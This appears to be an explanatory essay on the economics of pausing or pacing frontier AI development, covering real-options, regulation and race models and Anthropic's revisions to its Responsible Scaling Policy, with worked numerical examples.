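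Suppose full adoption brings 1 unit of benefit per period and, if AI is harmful, 4 units of damage. The planner values the second period at 0.9 times the first. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If the planner can learn by doing and can reverse the adoption, the limit rises to 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, for instance, full adoption loses 0.2 units on average in the first period but gains 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 in the second, because the planner stops if harm appears. (With benefit b, damage d and second-period weight w, the limit is (1 + w)b/(d + wb). Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the draft give a plus.)

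If adoption is irreversible, the planner should often adopt partway. With the same numbers, a planner who sees a 20% chance of harm should adopt at 69% of the maximum rate instead of fully, and one who sees a 28% chance should adopt at 42% instead of not at all, purely to learn. Gans summarises how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption compared with no learning. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more.

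| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. AI might weaken students' motivation by making it easier to cheat in exams, but it might also give them personal tuition, and Gans doubts that a laboratory could predict which effect would be larger. Tests reveal other dangers well, as AISI's did with the ability to break into networks. Learning by doing is least suited to a loss of control over AI, because society might not survive it.

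The case for waiting is strongest when a new model could cause irreversible harm and researchers can study the danger on existing models. It is weak when the harm is reversible and appears only in ordinary use. Much of what society learned about AI's effects on schools or jobs during a long pause would come from people using models already on the market, so pausing training while keeping those models available would lose less information than banning their use.

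### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, everyone has the same information. In practice, a developer runs tests that the government never sees. In the theory paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how to regulate a firm that knows more than the regulator, worries less about harm, and can't undo what it has developed.

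They find that one policy gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm learns privately. The regulator lets the firm develop the technology untaxed up to a limit and forbids it to go further, even if the firm's private news is good. The limit is the point at which the regulator would stop if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information, and it moves as that information changes. If the firm stops before the limit, its private news must be bad enough that a cautious regulator who knew it would have stopped too.

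The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit if it is safe and 4 units of harm if it isn't, and the firm bears half of the harm. Society should continue only if the chance of danger is below 20%, but the firm will continue if it is below 33%. After a year without accidents, the firm's estimate of the danger might fall from 32% to 28%. The firm is right to be more confident, but society would still want it to stop. Because such a firm always stops too late, learning a little can leave society worse off than learning nothing.

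*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by doing and by waiting. The best guarantee then comes from a speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator will still want to follow this policy later, so it doesn't have to make a binding promise. The same result holds if researchers can also make the technology safer over time.

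This gives theoretical support to pacing, including a pause, which is the special case where the cap stops rising for a while. However, the guarantee concerns the worst case, and a regulator that knew more about what the firm was learning could do better with another policy. The theory also assumes that a regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the cap, and it doesn't give a numerical level for the cap.

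### Growth, longer lives and extinction

A sum of money is a poor measure of a harm that could kill everyone. The economist Charles Jones, in *The AI Dilemma* (2023), instead asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society should continue as long as

g/m > the value of a year of life,

where g is the growth rate, m is the yearly risk, and the value of a year of life is measured in years of current consumption. Growth makes people richer, which makes their lives more valuable to them compared with further consumption, so at some point they should stop.

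Suppose g is 10%, m is 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, with a 33% chance of extinction over that period. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. The best stopping time is therefore very sensitive to assumptions about how much people value extra consumption. The model also assumes that society knows the risk from the start, so there is no reason to wait for information.

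The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers longer lives as well as higher consumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks only at the interests of people alive today and compares launching a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with surgery for a disease that will otherwise prove fatal. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. If it succeeded, he assumes it could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below

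1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching, and waiting may be better than both if safety research reduces the risk. With the same life expectancies and a steady fall in risk, people should wait until the risk reaches

(1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + k),

where k is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait about 9 years. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait about 4 years, and at 90% a year, about 20 months. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because too many would die while waiting for a small improvement. Bostrom finds this pattern across his cases. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, and the longest waits come in between.

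He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests that riskier systems fail more often, the best plan becomes a conditional pause, with no launch date fixed in advance. People launch soon if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. The tests have value only if the people in charge will act on the results.

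These figures depend heavily on counting only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but he cites his 2003 paper, which shows that very long delays can be right if future people's interests count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. Even among the living, an old or sick person has more to gain from an early launch than a young and healthy one. Some readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online expected people to quote it as general support for going faster, which an analysis this narrow doesn't justify.

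### Whether a pause can be undone

All these arguments for waiting assume that society can resume afterwards. If a pause had a probability s of becoming permanent, its value would fall in proportion to s. This risk matters more when the model could do more good. In the $50 billion harm example with no outside benefits, waiting would still be better than running the model now, because even never running it would be better. With $10 billion in outside benefits, running it now would be better if s were above about 10%.

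One worry is that investors would leave and not return. *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) describes a hypothetical international agency that restricts the most powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028. Investors expect some development to resume in 2030 but doubt that the agency will allow full speed. They would have good reason to finance fewer new data centres, and because the largest take two or three years to build, the shortage would outlast the pause. A commenter on the paper notes that money leaving AI would move to the next-best industry. This would limit the economy's overall loss, but AI developers would still have to win the investment back.

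The opposite worry is that investment would continue, chips would pile up, and capabilities would jump when the pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to calculate this effect. In its main scenario, a developer's computing power doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and the developer needs 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. If the developer paused for a year at the start and then gave research its usual half of the computing power, it would have four times as much to use and would work twice as fast. It would finish in about 11 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause would delay the final result by only about 5 months.

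The jump is avoidable if the rules also cover what happens after the pause. Gan shows that a developer resuming after a year could follow its original schedule exactly one year late by giving research an eighth of its computing instead of half, and could devote the freed computing to safety research. In his scenario, which uses a forecasting group's judgments rather than measurements, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. If the developer first does only safety research and then repeats the original schedule with all spare computing going to safety, the chance falls to 8%, even when safety research is barely productive enough to keep both the risk and the delay within the plan's limits. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research were any less productive, the plan could not meet both limits, and the limit on delay already reflects the danger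 that a rival catches up.

Gan separates the risk of advancing to a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the risk of existing models in use, which continues. If most of the danger comes from existing models, pausing training does little to reduce it.

After a pause, investors may have left, or accumulated chips may cause a jump when training resumes. These problems partly offset each other, because if investors leave, fewer chips accumulate and the jump is smaller. A government can influence the balance by choosing whether to restrict data centres or only training, but it can't easily avoid both problems.

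A pause might also become permanent for political reasons. Opponents point to bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes, which governments may never lift. Supporters reply that this is unlikely for AI because it already has many paying customers, and the companies and governments that expect to gain from better models would keep pressing for a restart. Neither cloning nor gene editing had comparable backing when governments banned it. Still, a pause that lasts "until it is safe" could continue indefinitely if nobody had agreed beforehand on how to test for safety.

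Katja Grace, an AI researcher who favours an early pause, argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that it would make later pauses easier. Grace writes that society shouldn't be attempting such an important step for the first time when everything depends on it. If an early pause does make later ones easier, a government would also have less reason to prolong a pause, because it could let training resume and still stop it again. Commenters answered that Covid-19 restrictions lost public support after people had lived through them. An early pause that seemed pointless could likewise make the next one harder.

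Grace and Bostrom differ most on timing. Bostrom's plan to move quickly and pause near the end only works if somebody can stop at the right moment. Grace thinks stopping would take a while, and that development would continue and become more dangerous in the meantime. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, agrees that a later pause would be harder to achieve. The US government quickly restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, which some of Grace's commenters cited as evidence that governments can act fast, but the order only limited who could use the models and didn't stop anyone from training new ones.

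### Waiting to legislate and preparing to act

Opponents of regulation also appeal to the value of waiting. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option of their own. They can make a rule now or wait until they know more, and they give up that flexibility if they act too early. He adds that waiting to pass new laws doesn't leave AI unregulated, because the US government already has more than 500 relevant rules, standards and other documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

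The argument for waiting to legislate is good when a mistaken law would be harder to undo than the harm it was meant to prevent. In the example with $50 billion of possible harm and no outside benefits, the harm would be harder to undo than the law. If the government waits a year to legislate, the developer starts the run, and society gets −$1.10 billion instead of $1.21 billion. The government can still legislate later, but society has lost the option to delay the run. Existing powers help only if they can stop the run before the harm occurs. Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection is of little use if it comes after an irreversible event.

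Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter propose "radical optionality." As Bullock (2026) explains it, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate very advanced AI if it arrives. They would protect whistleblowers, hire skilled staff, support independent testing, require companies to report important information, and encourage developers to secure their models against theft. Bullock expects these steps to improve security with little harm to innovation.

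The example shows what that ability can be worth. Suppose society waits a year and learns that the model is harmful, but the government has no power to stop it and the developer goes ahead. Waiting is then worth

(1.40 − 0.05 × 50) / 1.1 = −$1.00 billion,

compared with $1.21 billion if the government can act on the news. The power to stop the run adds $2.21 billion, so a government could spend a lot on inspectors and testing before the cost outweighed the benefit. But the power is worth this much only if the run hasn't started by the time the news arrives. If the developer is free to start today, the ability to regulate next year may come too late, and radical optionality alone doesn't protect against that.

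Bullock acknowledges that people who already think the danger justifies strict rules will find the proposal too weak. Libertarians may fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and Bullock admits that he can't rule out abuse. He also leaves open when the government should act, which is the hardest part of using any option.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence arrives. They think governments should err on the side of caution because the possible harm is so large. A rule that expires or comes up for review on a fixed date would fit this approach, since it restricts the irreversible step now but is easier to undo than a permanent rule.

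## How competition changes the value of waiting

Most of the earlier calculations assume that nobody takes the market while the developer waits. If a rival might take it, the developer may start early to get there first, which economists call preemption. Preemption can eliminate the value of waiting. In a race that endangers everyone, it may lead developers to deploy a model they expect to leave them worse off.

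### How strong the rivalry must be

In the $5 billion example, running now is worth $1.40 billion and waiting a year is worth $2.73 billion. If a rival has a probability q of taking the whole market during that year, waiting is worth (1 − q) × $2.73 billion, which is more than running now as long as q is below about 49%. A rival could also eliminate the value of waiting by taking only half the revenue in the good case, because the developer would then have no reason to run, with $5 billion of revenue and $5 billion of costs.

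Suppose two rival developers each face the decision in the example. Each has its own customers but loses them if it waits and the other starts. The table shows what each choice is worth to a developer, in billions of dollars.

| Developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival starts now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 2.73 | 0 |
| Start now | 1.40 | 1.40 |

This is a coordination game. Both developers do best if both wait, but each should start if it expects the other to. The table leaves out what a developer would gain by taking customers from a rival that waits. If that gain were more than $1.33 billion, each developer would do better to start whatever its rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both start even though both would have been better off waiting. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over which of these two games developers are playing.

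### When rivals all hold back

Competition can also lengthen the wait. Weeds (2002) models two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start research on the same patent in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*. The patent's value follows a random walk, and a firm that has started makes the discovery at a constant yearly rate, h. The first to succeed gets the patent, and the other gets nothing. Starting first helps, but a firm that starts later can still make the discovery first.

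In one possible outcome, a firm starts early and its rival follows much later. The first firm can't choose its ideal time, because if leading were worth more than following, the rival would start slightly sooner. The first firm therefore starts earlier, at the point where leading and following are worth the same, a result that Weeds takes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1985). If h is very high, the first firm starts as soon as the expected return covers the cost, so the textbook rule is correct again.

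In the other outcome, both firms wait and then start together. Each knows that if it starts first, the other will soon follow, so its head start would be short and would set off a patent race. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints for the finish.

The table shows how much the patent must be worth, in billions of dollars, before each firm starts a $5 billion research project. The figures come from Weeds's formulas, with 40% volatility, a 4% interest rate and no expected growth in the patent's value.

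| Success rate, h | Firm without a rival | First firm in a race | Second firm in a race | Both firms, if they delay together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 a year | 22.4 | 7.5 | 19.4 | Not stable |
| 0.02 a year | 56.0 | 35.4 | 60.0 | 74.6 |

Joint delay doesn't last at the higher rate because a head start is too valuable. At the lower rate, joint delay and starting early are both stable. Weeds expects the firms to delay together in that case because both do better, but either could still start early for fear that the other will.

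Frontier AI probably resembles the first row more than the second, since a run takes months and a short lead can win customers. Joint delay also isn't necessarily good for society. Weeds's model doesn't include harm to outsiders, and the firms in it wait longer to begin any research than they would if they cooperated. But the model does show that a firm can hold back out of self-interest if it expects its rival to respond.

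### Tan's suicide region

In *The Suicide Region* (2025), economist David Tan uses option theory to model two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. In the model, failure would hurt both players. Tan revised the paper in May 2026 under the title *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

The first player to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and creates value V, of which the other player, the follower, receives a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

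leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player would rather lead than follow when the first payoff is larger. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, and leading is better whenever V is above

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A worse catastrophe doesn't raise V_P, because the follower suffers it too. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't attack can expect to avoid the war. A more destructive war therefore gives that side more reason to hold back.

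Leading is profitable in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to be above

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between V_P and V_S the suicide region, where players rush to deploy even though they expect a loss. If I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 20, then V_P is 1.25 and V_S is 6.25. At V = 3, the leader expects 2.4 − 4 − 1 = −2.6 and the follower expects −4, so both players race to be first. A larger D widens the region because it raises V_S without changing V_P.

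The race gets worse if a player thinks it is safer than its rival. It then expects its lead to reduce the chance of catastrophe, which adds D × (π_self − π_rival) to the advantage of leading. Tan calls this the saviour premium. In the example, a player that rates its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75% gains a premium of 1, which equals the cost of deploying, so it would rather lead even if the AI were worth almost nothing. Both players may believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right, and the more they fear catastrophe, the stronger their incentive to race. By the same formula, a player that knows it is less safe has a reason to let its rival lead. If the rival's chance of safety were 90%, the player in the example would not want to lead until V reached 3.75.

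### What the cancellation assumes

Tan compares leading only with following. In both cases someone deploys an equally risky AI at the same moment, so a player that holds back prevents no harm. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is better than leading or following when V = 3.

Suppose that when one player holds back, the rival deploys with probability ρ and otherwise nobody does. With S = 0, the player should deploy only if V is above

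(I + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D) / π.

This equals V_P if the rival is certain to deploy and V_S if it is certain not to. At V = 3, the player should deploy only if ρ is above 65%. The size of the catastrophe, D, cancels out only when the rival is certain to deploy. Even if the rival is 90% likely to deploy, the player should hold back at V = 3 once D exceeds 70.

Even then, waiting can avoid harm if it leads the rival to deploy later. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. If one player's restraint delayed the other's deployment until π had risen from 0.8 to 0.9, the follower would expect to lose 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 2.6 it would expect to lose by leading now.

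The thresholds also don't measure the value of waiting. Tan lets V follow a random walk, but volatility, growth and the interest rate enter neither V_P nor V_S, which come only from comparing payoffs at a single moment. He acknowledges this and leaves the question of when best to deploy for future research. In Weeds's model, by contrast, each firm compares the value of leading with the value of both firms continuing to wait, and this comparison makes joint delay possible.

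A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says his result differs because their players choose before the race begins, whereas his treat the rival's acceleration as given. But the rival's acceleration may depend on what the player does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A developer that speeds up because it expects a rival to deploy may therefore make that deployment more likely.

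Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player one step. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. However, a player's odds of choosing it were more than 80% higher if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

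The findings about rivals are exploratory, because the data supported neither of the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't test whether shared harm cancels out.

### Where individual and joint interests part

Tan's revised paper adds a planner who cares about both players and so counts D twice. With S = 0, this planner would deploy only if V were above

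(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π,

which is 11.25 in the example. The table combines this threshold with the two earlier ones.

| Value, V | Player's best choice if the rival will deploy | Player's best choice if the rival will hold back | Best for both players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1.25 to 6.25 | Deploy first | Hold back | Hold back |
| 6.25 to 11.25 | Deploy first | Deploy | Hold back |
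| Above 11.25 | Deploy first | Deploy | Deploy |

Between 1.25 and 6.25, the players are in a coordination game, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Between 6.25 and 11.25, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would deploy even if it were sure the other would hold back.

Tan's December draft dismisses voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs. That objection is sound in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the coordination game an agreement can work without changing any payoff if it makes each player less sure that the other will deploy. At V = 3, it would have to bring ρ below 65%.

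Tan also expects little from "warning shots", disasters serious enough to frighten people but not to end the race. In his model they only raise players' estimates of D, which cancels out. But people could also learn from an accident that AI is less safe than they thought. If that lowered π from 0.8 to 0.5, V_P would rise only to 2, and players certain of their rival's deployment would still race at V = 3. But a player would race only if it was more than 95% sure that its rival would deploy, instead of 65%, so an accident that created even slight doubt about the rival's plans could stop the race.

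### Liability, shared gains and verification

Tan's main proposals change the payoffs. One is to make the leader pay an extra private liability if its AI turns out to be unsafe. Because the follower doesn't pay it, this cost doesn't cancel, and the threshold for leading rises to

(I + (1 − π) × liability) / ((1 − 2S)π).

The December draft sets out to raise this threshold to V_S and says that the liability must be at least S(I + (1 − π)D)/(1 − S). This formula can't be right. It gives zero when S = 0, although the winner then takes everything and the race is at its fiercest. Setting the draft's own two thresholds equal gives

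liability = [(1 − 2S)D − S × I/(1 − π)] / (1 − S),

which at S = 0 is D, the full social damage as the draft defines it. In the example the liability would be 20, and the threshold would rise from 1.25 to 6.25.

The revised paper replaces the faulty formula with one that targets the planner's threshold, which requires a liability of 2D, or 40. This figure also assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival would hold back, the leader already accounts for its own loss and needs to be charged only for the rival's, so a liability of D is enough. In general, the right liability at S = 0 is (1 + ρ)D.

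Tan is also inconsistent about when the leader pays. In the text, the leader forfeits collateral if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong, but in the formula it pays only if the AI is unsafe. If the leader were certain to lose the money, collateral of 8 would have the same effect as a liability of 40 with a 20% chance of being charged, but that is still eight times the cost of the project. Tan accepts that no company or state could post collateral for global ruin, and argues that smaller sums would still raise the threshold and suit severe but survivable accidents. Collecting them would be hard in the race he considers, between the United States and China, because no regulator has authority over both.

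His other proposal is to share the gains, for example through a windfall clause that obliges the winner to pass on part of its profits. The loser's share must be at least

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

or 44% in the example. If the players split the value equally, neither would ever want to lead, because the follower would receive as much without paying I. That would delay a safe and valuable AI as well as a dangerous one. The promise also has to survive the outcome. Tan assumes that the winner gains decisive power over the loser, but a winner that powerful could refuse to pay.

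Tan thinks that verification, such as monitoring computing power or independent audits, would reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, because a leader that could see its rival was far behind would have time for safety work. Near the end, verification could have the opposite effect, because a player that saw its rival about to deploy might release an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining verification with shared gains.

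### When a pause can depend on rivals

A developer can also promise to pause only for as long as its rivals do, as Anthropic does for part of its pacing. In the $5 billion example, suppose the developer notices at once when a rival starts and can then start its own run without losing customers. At worst, it starts a year late having learned nothing, and the run is worth $1.27 billion instead of zero. Waiting is then better than running now as long as the chance that the rival starts is below about 91%, compared with 49% for a developer that can't respond.

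*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when firms would restrain themselves without enforcement. In their model, two firms can change speed, pause or resume at any time, and each sees what the other does. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

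Let α be the yearly rate at which full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit, β the rate at which it lowers the rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the yearly risk is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety, the results are:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
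- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

The two limits differ because a firm that slows down alone loses growth at the full rate α for the progress it forgoes. When both firms slow down, each also avoids the damage from the other's progress, so its net loss is at the rate α − β. For example, if α = 0.30, β = 0.25 and g = 0.5, the limit is 15% a year for a firm that slows down alone and 2.5% a year when both slow down.

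In this model, then, greater danger favours restraint, whereas in Tan's model it doesn't. The risk depends on the leading firm, so a leader that pauses lowers it, at least until the rival catches up. The firms also advance gradually and can react to each other, while in Tan's model a single deployment ends the game. Competition in AI has so far been closer to gradual, with several companies repeatedly releasing rival models. Tan's model would fit better if one system could improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up.

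A pause of this kind also depends on noticing a breach quickly. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it. With the same illustrative numbers and a 6% discount rate, pacing can continue with a detection delay of up to about 13 months if the risk is 3% a year, but less than three months if the risk is 2.6%. Outside evaluators working at each company could shorten the delay because they would see models before release.

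Faster detection isn't always better, though. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until a disaster occurs. If trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make an early stop less likely, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Very fast detection makes an early stop possible again. A pause that begins for all companies on the same trigger would reduce this problem, because no company would have to stop first.

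The gap between rivals also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Preemption is most likely when the states are almost level, because a small gain in speed can then decide the winner. When one state is well ahead, it may choose to pause for fear of catastrophe while the other races to overtake it. If the leader's pause depended on the other state's restraint, it would then break down, even though the leader wanted to pause.

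Most of these models have only two players, and adding rivals makes such a pause harder to sustain. Suppose the player in Tan's example, at V = 3, has several rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of deploying if the others hold back. With four rivals, the chance that at least one deploys is 59%, and the player should still hold back. With five it is 67%, above the 65% limit, and the player should deploy first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. In some circumstances, letting firms commit themselves in advance can improve the outcome.

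## Binding commitments to pause under stated conditions

A developer that promises a conditional pause decides in advance which test result will stop its work and what will let it resume. In the language of real options, it fixes its exercise rule early, whereas the holder of an ordinary option can wait and decide with everything it knows by then. The developer gives up some flexibility, and following the rule will sometimes be the wrong choice. In return, the promise may prevent a bad decision under pressure, and it may change what other developers do.

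### What a promise costs and what it gains

Suppose the developer in the $5 billion example already knows it faces the good case, and then a safety test flags the model it is about to train. Pausing for a year costs it $0.45 billion. If the danger is real, going ahead would do $4 billion of harm, mostly to other people, and a year of work would remove the flaw. If the test result is a false alarm, the pause achieves nothing. The developer can find out whether the danger is real by investigating further.

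A developer that is free to choose, and chooses well, pauses only when the danger is real. A developer that has bound itself pauses either way. Let p be the chance that an alarm is correct, c the cost of the pause, H the harm, and d the chance that an unbound developer would go ahead despite a real danger. The promise is worth making if

p × d × (H − c) > (1 − p) × c.

The left side is the value of preventing bad decisions, and the right side is the value of the flexibility the developer gives up. The table shows the expected cost after an alarm, including harm to outsiders, in billions of dollars.

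| Chance the alarm is correct, p | Bound to pause | Free, always chooses well | Free, always goes ahead | Promise is better if d is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.23 | 2.00 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Never |

A binding promise to pause is worthwhile when the test that triggers it is fairly reliable, even if the developer would usually have done the right thing without the promise. But if nine in ten alarms are false, obeying the test is worse than ignoring it.

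The value of d is probably well above zero, because most of the harm falls on other people and the staff who investigate the alarm usually want their model to succeed. Adner and Levinthal describe this second problem for any project without a fixed stopping rule. The promise must also be expensive to break. In the example, the developer saves $0.45 billion by breaking it, so a loss of reputation worth $0.3 billion would not deter it. When only $0.5 billion of spending remains, a year's pause costs $0.86 billion, so the penalty needed is nearly twice as large as in the example.

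Even a decision-maker with perfect judgement and good intentions can gain from being bound. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where a government would like nobody to build houses. The government could discourage building by promising never to put up flood defences. But once people live there, defending them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build. A government that makes the best decision at every moment therefore ends up worse off than one that can hold itself to its promise not to build defences.

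A developer's rivals are in the same position as the house builders. Each of the two developers earns $2.73 billion if both wait, $1.40 billion if it starts now, and nothing if it waits while the other starts. Each should therefore wait only if it is at least 51% sure that the other will. If one developer's promise raises its rival's confidence from 40% to 60%, the rival will wait instead of starting, and the first developer gains $1.33 billion and has no reason to break its promise afterwards. But if it could earn more than $2.73 billion by starting while its rival waits, it would want to break the promise as soon as the rival relied on it. A rival that foresees this will ignore the promise unless breaking it would be expensive.

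Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them. They also recommend institutions that make the rules slow to change. For instance, they suggest that new economic policy rules could take effect only after a two-year delay.

### Anthropic's pause clause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). When a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help somebody make biological weapons, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later. It had therefore promised to stop work on the most dangerous models without deciding which safeguards would let it resume.

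When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten policy, it said that the need to comply with the old one had led its staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. It also said it had put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic had already made the rule more flexible several times. In October 2024, it replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was well short of each threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude all sophisticated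 insiders, arguing that they added little to the risks in question. Each change may have been a sensible response to experience, as McGrath and colleagues would expect. But a developer might make similar changes to avoid its own trigger, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the unconditional promise. It gave three main reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
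- Governments had not responded. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade others to act, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

Each reason affects the value of the promise. Ambiguous tests lower p, and a promise that nobody responds to brings no gain from influencing others. If the developer has no way to end a pause, it loses its whole $5 billion profit instead of $0.45 billion, which in the example is more than the harm the pause prevents. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability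 to do safety research.

The timing supports the critics' charge, which Tech Trenches put in its title, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it removed the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have hurt the company most. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts this behaviour. Such a promise is meant to bind the developer when it would rather continue, so a strong wish to continue is not by itself a reason to drop it.

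Defenders can answer that a developer that doubts it can keep a promise should admit this early and openly. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily comply, but it rejected this because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic's first and third reasons are good arguments for a clearer trigger and an achievable condition for resuming, but they don't show that the promise had to depend on what competitors did. That conclusion rests on the argument about rivals, which is only as strong as the evidence that they would race ahead whatever Anthropic did.

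### Promises that depend on competitors

The version of the policy in force since 8 July 2026 contains narrower promises, in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
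| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying work if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

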